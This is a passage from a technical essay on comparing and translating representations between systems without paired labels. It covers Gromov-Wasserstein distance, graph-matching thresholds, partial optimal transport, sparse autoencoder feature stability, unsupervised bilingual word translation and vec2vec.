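To compare two systems without labels, one needs a score that searches over matchings instead of taking one as given. The most widely used is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which Facundo Mémoli set out in 2011. Give each concept a weight, so that the weights in each system sum to 1. A matching is a table P, in which P_ij is the amount of weight that goes from concept i in A to concept j in B. Each row must sum to the weight of its concept in A, and each column to the weight of its concept in B. For finite systems, the definition in *The Joint Gromov Wasserstein Objective for Multiple Object Matching* (2025) becomes

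GW_p(A, B) = ½ × minimum over P of [Σ |d_A(i, k) − d_B(j, l)|^p P_ij P_kl]^(1/p)

where the sum runs over all i and k in A and all j and l in B. If P pairs the concepts one to one with equal weights, p = 2 gives half the root-mean-square change in distance. As p grows, the expression approaches half the distortion.

The result is a true distance between systems. It obeys the triangle inequality, and it is zero exactly when some pairing preserves all the distances and weights. So unlike RSA or CKA, it can show that two unlabelled systems have the same geometry.

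The distance doesn't show whether the matching is unique. Ana's rectangle of colours is at distance zero from Ben's, and all four perfect translations attain that minimum. Between the points at 0, 1, 4 and 6 and those at 0, 1.5, 4.5 and 6, the distance with p = 2 is about 0.18, and both the direct and the reversed matching attain it. A half-and-half blend of the two fits far worse than either, so a search will tend to settle on one of them, depending on where it starts, and its result won't show that the other is equally good. To learn whether the matching is unique, one also has to search for the second-best matching.

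### How much noise a matching can survive

In *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked out how much noise can be added to a shuffled copy of a set of points before the original order can no longer be recovered from the two tables of distances alone. They drew n points in d dimensions from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction. They then made a second copy in a secret order and added independent noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate.

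For low dimensions, meaning d much smaller than log n, they found two thresholds. Every pair can be recovered exactly if σ is much smaller than n^(−2/d). Almost exact recovery, where the share of errors vanishes as n grows, is possible if σ is much smaller than n^(−1/d). They proved that no method can do essentially better.

A short calculation explains both exponents. Noise of size σ can confuse two points that are within about σ of each other. The chance that a given pair is this close is roughly σ^d, and there are about n² pairs, so noise can confuse about n²σ^d of them. Avoiding all errors requires this number to be far below 1, so σ must be far below n^(−2/d). Limiting errors to a small share of the points requires it to be far below n, so σ must be far below n^(−1/d). The first threshold is also the typical distance between the closest two points in the cloud, and the second is the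 typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbour.

| Points | Dimensions | Noise scale for almost exact recovery | Noise scale for exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The figures leave out constant factors, so they are orders of magnitude, not cut-offs. Matching gets harder with more items, because the points crowd together, and easier with more dimensions, because the points spread out.

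The impossibility result holds even for someone who has the correctly aligned coordinates of both clouds, not just the distances. Ana would face the same limit if Ben told her exactly how his sheet was turned. At these noise levels, she fails because too many points are nearly in the same place.

Rough positions can be recovered under far more noise than exact matches can. *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (Even, Ganassali and colleagues, 2024) counts a wrong match as a small error if it lands close to the right point. In low dimensions, this error stays small as long as σ is small compared with 1/√d, however many points there are. With a million points in two dimensions, noise of 0.05 would ruin the individual matches but could still leave each point matched to one nearby.

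The method first finds the rotation by counting how many points lie in each direction. In one dimension, the only question is whether the second cloud has been flipped. If the first cloud has 5,050 positive points and 4,950 negative ones, and the second has 4,955 positive and 5,045 negative, the second has probably been flipped. A bell-shaped cloud is symmetrical on average, so the method can detect the flip only from chance imbalances in the sample.

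The matching can tolerate more noise when d is much larger than log n. Niu, Schramm and Xu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts*, describe the noise by the correlation ρ between the coordinates of a point and those of its noisy copy, after undoing the rotation. They prove that the distances determine the whole matching if ρ² is at least a constant times the larger of (log n)/d and √((log n)/n). For 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, these two quantities are 0.007 and 0.08. So, constants aside, the distances could still determine the matching if noise made up about nine tenths of the variance. In high dimensions, random points have no close neighbours, and each point's distances to all the others form a distinctive profile.

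The favourable results in high dimensions may not carry over to neural networks, even those with thousands of neurons. A network's representation may vary appreciably in far fewer directions than it has neurons. Concepts also cluster, and if a cluster is a hundredth as wide as the whole cloud of concepts, noise equal to 1% of the cloud's width is as large as the cluster. Two networks with different training can also disagree systematically about a whole group of concepts, whereas the noise in these models is independent. The results are best read as showing what is possible when concepts are well spread out.

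Information about the items themselves can also help match them. Ahmad Yarandi and Ganassali (2026), in *Sharp Statistical Thresholds for Attributed Gaussian Graph Matching*, studied items that have both their own features and relations to one another. With relations alone, their model has an all-or-nothing transition. Adding features creates a range in which one can match almost every item but not all of them.

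### Finding the matching

These thresholds describe what someone with unlimited computing power could do. Finding the matching is a separate problem. The usual approach is to look for the pairing π that minimises the total squared mismatch:

minimise Σ (d_A(i, j) − d_B(π(i), π(j)))² over all one-to-one pairings π

This is a quadratic assignment problem. An older example is deciding which factory to build on which site when the factories ship goods to one another. The cost of putting one factory on a site depends on where the others go, just as the fit between Ana's red and a dot on Ben's sheet depended on her other colours. No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently, and as Niu and colleagues note, even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard in the worst case. Recognising a perfect match is easier. *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues,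 2026) points out that László Babai's algorithm for exactly matching graphs takes only slightly more than polynomial time.

Noisy matching is hard because one has to find the pairing and the rotation together. If one knows the rotation, one can score each possible pair of points separately, and a standard method finds the best pairing of n points in about n³ steps. If one knows the pairing, a formula gives the best rotation. Wang and colleagues found that alternating between these two steps performs rather poorly from a random starting point.

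The Umeyama algorithm, from 1988, is a better method in low dimensions. It finds the main axes of each cloud and lines them up in order of length. Each axis could point either way, so the algorithm tries all 2^d combinations of directions and solves the easy pairing problem for each. There are 32 combinations in five dimensions and about 10^301 in 1,000 dimensions. Gong and Li (2024), in *The Umeyama algorithm for matching correlated Gaussian geometric models*, proved that the algorithm succeeds at noise levels within a factor of d³ of both thresholds.

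High dimensions therefore need other methods, and until recently the known ones tolerated almost no noise. Niu and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers the whole matching if ρ² is above about 0.58 and d is at least a suitable power of log n. It describes each point by weighted counts of tree-shaped patterns in the data and matches points whose counts agree. The 0.58 threshold is still far from the 0.08 in the example above, and nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can close that gap.

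Huang and colleagues went further, in a slightly different model where the algorithm is given only whether each pair of points is close. They showed that any fixed positive correlation is enough for a polynomial-time algorithm, though the running time can be impractically long. The algorithm starts from K correctly matched pairs, which it finds by trying every possibility, and its running time grows roughly as n^(K+2), where n is the number of points. By their rough calculation, K must exceed 1/r⁴, where r is the correlation between the two systems' records of which pairs are close. For r = 0.5 and 1,000 points, that means 17 matched pairs and something like 10^57 steps. If somebody supplies 17 correct matches, the time falls to roughly n³, or 10^9 steps.

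A matching can therefore fail for two reasons, and a researcher who knows the true pairing can tell which applies by comparing its mismatch with that of the matching the algorithm found. If the true pairing fits better, the search failed, and more computing or a better algorithm may help. If the wrong matching fits as well or better, searching for the best fit can't single out the true pairing, and the researcher needs better data or information beyond the distances.

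## Partial matches: concepts that are missing, split or merged

The matchings so far paired systems with the same number of concepts, and each concept had a true partner. Real world models rarely meet these conditions. For example, chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which has no counterpart in modern chemistry. A partial match pairs only some of the concepts, or joins one concept to several.

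### Rivers, streams and carbon

In a one-to-many match, one concept splits into several. For example, the old concept of carbon corresponds to carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14. In the other direction, the match is many-to-one, and the three newer concepts merge. A utility function carries over fairly well when a concept splits, since each new concept can start with the old one's utility. It is harder to carry over when concepts merge. If carbon-12 is worth 1 and carbon-14 is worth 0, the right utility for "carbon" depends on how much of each there is.

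English and French words for flowing water match many-to-many. English distinguishes a river from a stream by size, while French distinguishes a *fleuve*, which runs into the sea, from a *rivière*, which runs into another river. A river can therefore be a *fleuve* or a *rivière*, and a *rivière* can be a river or a stream, so neither pair of words simply subdivides the other.

One can still coarse-grain both systems by replacing each group of concepts with one broader concept. River and stream become "watercourse", and so do *fleuve* and *rivière*. The translation between the broader concepts is one-to-one, but it can translate only goals that treat all watercourses alike.

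### Forcing a match

Suppose Ana and Ben each have names for four shades of grey. On a light meter's brightness scale, Ana's shades are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and Ben's are at 1, 2, 3 and 4. They share three shades, but Ben has no name for Ana's darkest shade, and Ana has no name for Ben's brightest.

If every shade must have a partner, the matching with the smallest total squared mismatch pairs 0 with 1, 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 4, for a total of 4. Keeping the three correct pairs would force 0 to pair with 4, for a total of 16. One missing concept on each side therefore makes all four pairs wrong, even though a light meter had already made Ana's shades comparable with Ben's.

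Partial optimal transport avoids this by matching only a share s of the total weight. With C_ij as the mismatch between concept i in A and concept j in B, and P_ij as the weight matched between them, one solves

minimise Σ C_ij P_ij, with row sums at most 1/N_A, column sums at most 1/N_B, and Σ P_ij = s

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of concepts. Setting s to 3/4 in the example gives the three correct pairs and leaves the other two shades alone.

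An alternative to fixing s is to add a penalty λ for each unit of weight left unmatched on either side. Leaving out a pair then adds 2λ per unit of weight, so, as *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) explains, matching a pair adds more than leaving it out if its mismatch exceeds 2λ. Unbalanced optimal transport makes this cut-off gradual. *Shape-of-You* (2026) uses a version of it to match parts of photographs. The total weight leaving or reaching each item may differ from its quota, and a setting ρ controls the penalty for the difference. An isolated pair with mismatch c keeps a share e^(−c/2ρ) of its weight matched, so close pairs keep nearly all their weight and a pair with c = 2ρ keeps 37%. As ρ grows, the method approaches matching everything.

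### Who sets the threshold?

Each method needs a number that the data don't supply. Suppose Ben's second shade is at 2.5 instead of 2. If each shade counts as one unit, any penalty between 0.125 and 2.5 per unmatched unit still gives the right three pairs. A lower penalty drops the true pair of 2 and 2.5, and a higher one brings back the forced matching. *Take It or Leave It* (2026) describes the same trade-off in comparing two instruments' measurements of ocean waves, where a low penalty leaves real wave energy unmatched and a high one causes noise to be matched. The range of good penalties is wide in the shades example because the one true mismatch is small compared with the gaps between shades. If the mismatch and the gaps are similar in size, there may be no good penalty.

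*Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) uses a rule of thumb to set s, the share of neurons to match. It plots the total mismatch in the best match against the share left out and looks for a sharp bend. One simulation compared 120 artificial neurons with 190. On each side, 100 had true partners and the rest were noise. The correct s was 100/190, or 0.53, but the rule gave 0.47, which excluded the noise and also some true matches. If the curve has no clear bend, the rule can give a meaningless value.

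Forced matching can rank two models in the wrong order. In another of their simulations, model A contained all 100 neurons of a reference system plus 60 noise neurons, and model B contained 80 of the reference neurons plus 20 others. Forced matching scored A at 0.34 and B at 0.42. Partial matching scored A at 0.72 and B at 0.65, which is the correct order.

The gain in accuracy can come with a large loss of coverage. Kapoor and colleagues also matched small regions of two people's brains, using scans of their responses to photographs. For one pair of visual areas, the share of matches that linked regions in the same area of both brains rose from 83% to 97%, but only 42% of the regions remained matched. For several other pairs of areas, the share improved by less than one percentage point.

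Leaving concepts out also affects whether a match is unique. In the earlier example of points at 0, 1, 5, 6 and 8, only the point at 8 made the translation unique, so the match becomes ambiguous if the other system lacks that point. If only one concept is matched, using distances alone, any partner fits perfectly because there are no distances to compare. A low mismatch between two unlabelled systems means little unless the match covers enough concepts.

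### Matching neurons one at a time

Individual neurons are a natural place to look for partners. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image network from different random starting weights. The copies' accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers showed two copies the same pictures and correlated the responses of each neuron in one with those of every neuron in the same layer of the other.

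Li and colleagues then matched the neurons in two ways. One method gave every neuron its own partner, and the other paired each neuron with its best match, even if that match was already paired with another neuron. The two methods agreed for many neurons, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, so one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

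Many neurons had no good partner under either method. The share of neurons with no match correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

Some neurons with no single match in the other network matched a small group of neurons instead. When the researchers predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty for using many, they needed an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 of the 256 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons in the two networks cover similar subspaces (sets of directions in which the responses can vary) but divide them up differently. In the third to fifth layers, even sums without the penalty predicted poorly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the networks differed there or the fitting had failed.

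### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons may be the wrong things to match, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites each vector x of neural activity as a sum of a few items from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each d is a fixed direction, each f measures how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than neurons. The f's are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. The autoencoder learns the directions by being trained to reproduce x. A common type, TopK, keeps only the k most active features for each input. An older type, ReLU, penalises activity instead of capping the number of active features. People interpret a feature by looking at the text or pictures that activate it.

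If the features were the network's real concepts, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should learn them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector (which detects it) and its decoder vector (the direction d) were both matched to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on a smaller model, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

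Two studies followed individual features across runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) trained three autoencoders for each of three values of k. Both compared only the directions d, again with a cut-off of 0.7.

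| | Network | Features | Test | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, k = 64 | 16,384 | in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, k = 64 | 8,192 | in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, k = 128 | 8,192 | in both of two other runs | 56% |
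| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, k = 256 | 8,192 | in both of two other runs | 3% |

The higher figures come from smaller autoencoders and from tests that ignore the encoder vectors, so they are consistent with the lower ones. All three studies found that raising k reduces recurrence. The collapse at k = 256 is partly an artefact, because 79% of those features were almost never active. Even so, only about 16% of the active ones recurred. Longer training increases recurrence up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of features that recur in at most 5% of runs levelled off at about 8%.

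Some features that appear in only one autoencoder can still be described accurately. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active. But plausible descriptions are weak evidence of real concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from an untrained GPT-2 could also have high-scoring descriptions, although almost none of those features recurred.

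### Features that split and combine

The number of features an autoencoder can use also changes which ones it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features to test whether any size gives a canonical list, meaning a unique and complete list of features that don't break down further.

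One experiment added features one at a time from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it got worse, the feature duplicated information already there. Features tended to improve the reconstruction when they had no close counterpart, meaning that their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

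Other features split. In earlier work that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger autoencoder, for letters, digits and encoded text. They also found the reverse, where a feature in the larger autoencoder combines several from the smaller one. They illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because each object then activates one feature instead of two. Each colour or shape then corresponds to three combinations, and each combination to one colour and one shape, so the match is many-to-many.

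A similarity cut-off can hide the fact that a concept is a combination of others. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of equal length, "blue square" lies halfway between them and has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it counts as a match for both at a cut-off of 0.7. If a third such property is added, such as "large", the cosine with each falls to 0.58 and the combination appears to be entirely new.

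To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large autoencoder. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, space, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. With about four components per feature, the method explained 55% of the variation in the directions. The large autoencoder's features are therefore partly combinations of simpler ones, but much of the variation remains unexplained. The researchers conclude that no single autoencoder size gives the right list of features, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task.

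### The same space with different features

Two sets of features can cover exactly the same space without a single match. Take three perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and compare them with

b₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, b₂ = (2, −1, 2)/3, b₃ = (−1, 2, 2)/3

These are also perpendicular and of length 1. Any point in three dimensions is a weighted sum of the features in either set, but the largest cosine between features from different sets is 2/3, so no pair reaches 0.7. Any two features in the same set are √2 apart, so all six ways of pairing the two sets preserve distances exactly.

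Requiring that few features be active often settles the choice. If the network uses the first three directions one at a time, writing (1, 0, 0) in the second set takes three features, ⅔b₁ + ⅔b₂ − ⅓b₃. One of those amounts is negative, which sparse autoencoders don't allow. The choice is less clear when many features share few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time. Features in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs, although the plane itself turned up in roughly the same place across runs.

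They think something similar happens in GPT-2. The features that rarely recur across runs occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and a subspace fitted to these unstable features in one run describes those from another run well. This is reasonable evidence, but it is much less clear-cut than the evidence from the artificial data. The unstable features effectively use 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, and a subspace that large constrains its features far less than a plane does.

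Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions, with many similar directions nearby, were more likely to recur, which fits this explanation poorly. They had expected these features to be the least stable, because there would be more ways to divide a crowded region up. The extra chances of a match above 0.7 in a crowded region don't fully explain the result, since matched features were active on the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had correlations near zero. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent. Shared subspaces may still explain many of the features that fail to recur, but crowding alone doesn't make a feature ambiguous.

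### Features shared by different networks

When two networks are compared, mismatches between their features can come from real differences between the networks as well as from the instability of the autoencoders. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from two language models by how strongly their activity correlated on the same text. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They then compared the geometry of the remaining features' directions.

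A measure related to CCA gave 0.70 for the middle layers of two of Google's Gemma models, against 0.009 for random pairings. RSA gave 0.195, against less than 0.001. The relation is real, but the low RSA score shows that the distances between features agree only weakly. Both scores describe a selected fifth of the pairs. Groups of related features sometimes agreed better. In two small Pythia models, 24 emotion features scored 0.83 on the CCA-related measure, against 0.15 when shuffled. But 21 country features in a pair of Gemma models did not score clearly higher than shuffled pairs.

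One can also build the correspondence into the autoencoder. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single list of 6,144 features for three vision networks, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. Each training step converts one network's response to a picture into the shared features, then uses them to reconstruct all three networks' responses to that picture. Feature 17 in one network therefore corresponds to feature 17 in the others by design. The method needs the networks' responses to the same pictures, so it does not solve unpaired translation.

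More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three networks. The hundred or so most important ones were active on the same parts of pictures in all three networks 50–80% of the time. Other features were active almost entirely in one network. DinoV2 had its own features for converging lines of perspective and for the tilt of a scene, which makes sense because its training involves matching different views of one picture.

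Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared features with those from an ordinary autoencoder for each network. With a looser cut-off of 0.5, only 23% of the features matched for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for ViT. Shared training may find concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary autoencoders for the same network also learn many different features, so a low overlap is hard to interpret without measuring the overlap between those two as well.

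### Different networks or an unstable tool?

When a feature has no partner in another network, the second network may lack the concept, or the two autoencoders may have divided the same activity into different features. The experiments with different starting weights use only one network, so a missing concept can't explain their unmatched features. They also provide a baseline for comparing networks. If two autoencoders for one network share 42% of their features, a 42% overlap between two networks would be no evidence that the networks differ.

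Better tools can reduce the disagreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched features of carefully designed TopK autoencoders. ReLU autoencoders are more consistent still. In GPT-2, 81% of their features recurred in nearly every run with about 62 active at a time, against 52% for TopK with 64 active. However, the ReLU autoencoders explained less of the network's activity, 83% against 89%. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed GPT-2's activity almost as well as ordinary ones.

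A feature that recurs may still be a product of the method, since a tool that always divides up a space in the same arbitrary way would pass any test of recurrence. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every autoencoder in a widely used public collection from the same random seed. They suspect this helped an earlier study match features between a model's layers.

Some differences between networks are probably real. *Convergent Learning* found unmatched neurons without using an autoencoder, but this is not conclusive. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that networks can spread the same features over their neurons in different arrangements. DinoV2's perspective features are better evidence, because the shared autoencoder's training favoured features that work for all three networks, yet these worked only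 for DinoV2.

Many of the features that fail to recur seem unimportant for most purposes. In GPT-2, unstable features mostly respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them barely affected the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But unstable features are also active less than half as often as stable ones, so their small average effect is weak evidence that they don't matter for a goal that depends on a rare concept.

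## Experiments in translation without paired examples

A method can map whole vectors from one network to another without identifying the features in them, so unstable features don't rule out translation. Several methods do this without matched pairs, and some translate nearly every item correctly. To test a method, researchers typically hold back a list of true pairs, let the method find a translation, and count how often the true partner is the nearest candidate to an item's translation.

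### Words in two languages

A word embedding gives each word a vector, and training places words that occur in similar contexts close together. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the embeddings of different languages have similar shapes, and they used 5,000 known word pairs to learn a linear map from one language's vectors to another's. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues learned such a map without known pairs. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on each language's Wikipedia, kept the 200,000 most frequent words, and found the map W in two steps.

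The first step is adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish English vectors transformed by W from real Spanish vectors, while training adjusts W to make the discriminator fail. When the discriminator can only guess, the two clouds of points overlap. A correction after each update keeps W close to a rotation or reflection, so distances among the English words barely change.

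The second step builds a dictionary from this rough overlap. The method takes frequent words, keeps only pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour, and treats them as translations. The Procrustes formula then gives the rotation that fits these pairs best.

To translate a word, one could now look up the nearest Spanish vector. But some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of a great many words, and others are the nearest neighbour of none. Conneau and colleagues therefore scored each candidate by

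2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where r is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. This lowers the score of words in crowded regions.

On 1,500 test words, the method found a correct Spanish translation for 81.7%, compared with 81.4% for a supervised map learned from 5,000 known pairs. It also did as well as the supervised map for French and German, but worse for Russian (44.0% against 51.7%) and Chinese (32.5% against 42.7%). A simpler method, much like the Umeyama algorithm, failed. It matched only the averages and spreads of the two clouds and then chose a direction for each axis.

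Some errors matter more than others. In a word-by-word translation from Esperanto, a sentence about talking to a neighbour across a fence came out with "barrier" for "fence", which does little harm, and "sorry" for "I", which removes the reference to the speaker.

### Where word translation failed

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the same method on languages that were not in the original experiments. They compared it with a version that skips adversarial training and starts from words spelled identically in both languages, such as names. The table gives the percentage of English words translated correctly.

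| From English to | No pairs | Identically spelled words as a start |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |

The method failed on Greek, Estonian and Finnish because its search didn't find a good rotation. The right-hand column shows that a fairly good one existed for all three languages, and both versions use the same formula to fit the rotation. Søgaard and colleagues mention in a footnote that about one run in ten succeeded on these languages, reaching roughly the Turkish level. A single failed run on Finnish therefore didn't mean that Finnish and English arrange their concepts too differently to translate.

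*A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar explanation for distant pairs such as English and Japanese, where accuracy was also 0%. The refinement step improves a rough dictionary only if it is already good enough, and for these languages the first step doesn't produce one that is.

The training text and algorithm mattered as much as the language. The method worked well when the English and Spanish vectors came from the same kind of text, whether parliamentary debates, Wikipedia or medical documents, but scored close to zero when the kinds of text differed. Accuracy also fell from 81.9% to zero when the English vectors came from an algorithm that predicts a word's surroundings and the Spanish vectors came from one that predicts a word from its surroundings, although the Spanish vectors still predicted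 human judgments of similarity about as well.

Conneau and colleagues saw a milder version of this within English. They could align two sets of English vectors perfectly if both came from the same corpus, but had more trouble aligning vectors from Wikipedia with vectors from news articles, especially for rare words. A difference between languages can't explain this, because both sets were in English. Much of the method's success therefore depends on using Wikipedia, whose editions in different languages cover similar topics in similar ways.

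Søgaard and colleagues also tested how well the structures match by linking each of the ten most frequent English nouns to its nearest neighbour and doing the same for the German translations. The two graphs had different shapes. Among ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one gave matching graphs. So the method can translate four words in five between languages whose neighbour graphs almost never match exactly. A looser comparison used the eigenvalues of each graph's Laplacian matrix, which summarise the graph's overall shape. It correlated strongly (0.89) with the method's accuracy across eight language pairs. But computing it for those pairs required known translations, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them for an unknown language.

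### Different languages or too little training?

Even with a dictionary, a rotation translates some languages much better than others. This may be because languages divide up the world differently, but Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) argue in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* that much of the difference comes from too little training data. They gave their method 1,000 or 5,000 known word pairs, so their experiments test whether a good translation exists, not whether it can be found without such pairs.

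Their clearest evidence comes from mapping English to English. They trained one set of word vectors fully and stopped training another early. Each word's correct match is itself, but the map matched all the frequent words correctly only after the second set had trained on about 400 million words. Infrequent words took about 600 million. Wikipedia has far less text than that in most small languages.

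Vulić and colleagues also shrank the Spanish data to the size of other languages' data. They scored translations by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the right translation in the list of candidates. Spanish scored 0.572 with its full Wikipedia and Quechua scored 0.066. When they cut the Spanish text to about 400,000 words, the amount they had for Quechua, Spanish fell to 0.037 and Quechua scored 0.054. For Basque, matching the size and topics of the texts and removing word endings reduced the gap to Spanish from 0.291 to 0.129. The gap shrank mainly because Spanish got worse, as one would expect if the same handicaps had been lowering Basque's score. The remaining 0.129 may reflect a real difference between the languages.

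More text doesn't solve the search problem, however. Søgaard and colleagues retrained the Finnish vectors on 1.7 billion words, and the method without pairs still translated nothing correctly. Some mismatches will also remain after any amount of training. The Spanish word *dedo* covers both fingers and toes, so no one-to-one map can translate it into English.

### vec2vec

Word translation has an advantage over most other problems because both vocabularies contain a word for nearly every common thing. vec2vec, by Jha and colleagues, translates vectors for whole passages and learns from two collections with no passage in common. Each collection holds a million passages from questions and Wikipedia answers, and a different text encoder converts each collection into vectors.

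The program sends vectors from both encoders into a shared space through an input network for each encoder, and out again through an output network for each. To translate from A to B, it uses A's input network and B's output network. Training combines four demands:

- Adversarial: discriminators should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, or to tell which encoder a vector in the shared space came from.
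- Reconstruction: a vector that goes into the shared space and back out to its own encoder should come back unchanged.
- Cycle consistency: a vector translated from A to B and back to A should also return to where it started.
- Preservation of relations: translation should leave the dot products between passages as they were.

The preservation term, the cycle term and the discriminators on the shared space all seem to be necessary in practice. For one pair of encoders, the full method found the right passage among 8,192 candidates 91% of the time. Removing any one of them, or leaving the settings untuned, reduced this to 0%.

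Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on 20 translations among five encoders, with accuracies between 82% and 100%. Six of these are much weaker evidence than their scores suggest, because they connect three encoders that all started from BERT and need no translation. Treating an E5 vector as a GTE vector finds the right passage at least 99% of the time. In the other 14 cases, untranslated vectors score 0%, while vec2vec still scores between 82% and 100%. Standard matching algorithms also score 0% on these 14, even though they were given vectors for the same passages from both encoders. These 14 cases are strong evidence that the geometry of text encoders can be enough to recover individual items.

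Translation got worse as the systems or the texts became less alike. On tweets, accuracy was 80% or higher for all but one translation. On hospital records, it ranged from 1% to 60% between encoders of different families. Translating to or from CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures with their captions, was harder still. Accuracy was 72% from CLIP to the encoder Granite, 35% from Granite to CLIP, and about 0% between CLIP and GTE in either direction.

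A translated vector may keep some of a record's content even when it can't be matched to that record. Vec2vec's translations from Granite to GTE identified the right hospital record only 8% of the time. But when Jha and colleagues listed the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, that were closest to each translated vector, the list included at least one of the patient's conditions 36% of the time. The figure was 13% for untranslated vectors and 100% for genuine GTE vectors.

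The method is also unstable. Jha and colleagues trained it from 15 random starting points for a pair of unrelated encoders, and only three runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. For two related encoders, 14 runs did, but their vectors needed no translation. The main results come from the best of several runs.

### A faster method with fewer freedoms

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, suspected that the adversarial networks were unnecessary and that a rotation would do. The resulting method works as follows:

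1. Centre each cloud of vectors and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each cloud into 20 clusters, and match the clusters by comparing their similarities to one another, a quadratic assignment problem.
3. Repeat this 30 times with new clusters, and describe each passage by its similarity to all the matched clusters.
4. Pair each passage in A with the average of the 50 passages in B whose descriptions are most similar, and compute the best rotation.
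5. Improve the rotation by applying it, finding new neighbours, and fitting again, 50 to 100 times. Finish with one correction based on 500 clusters.

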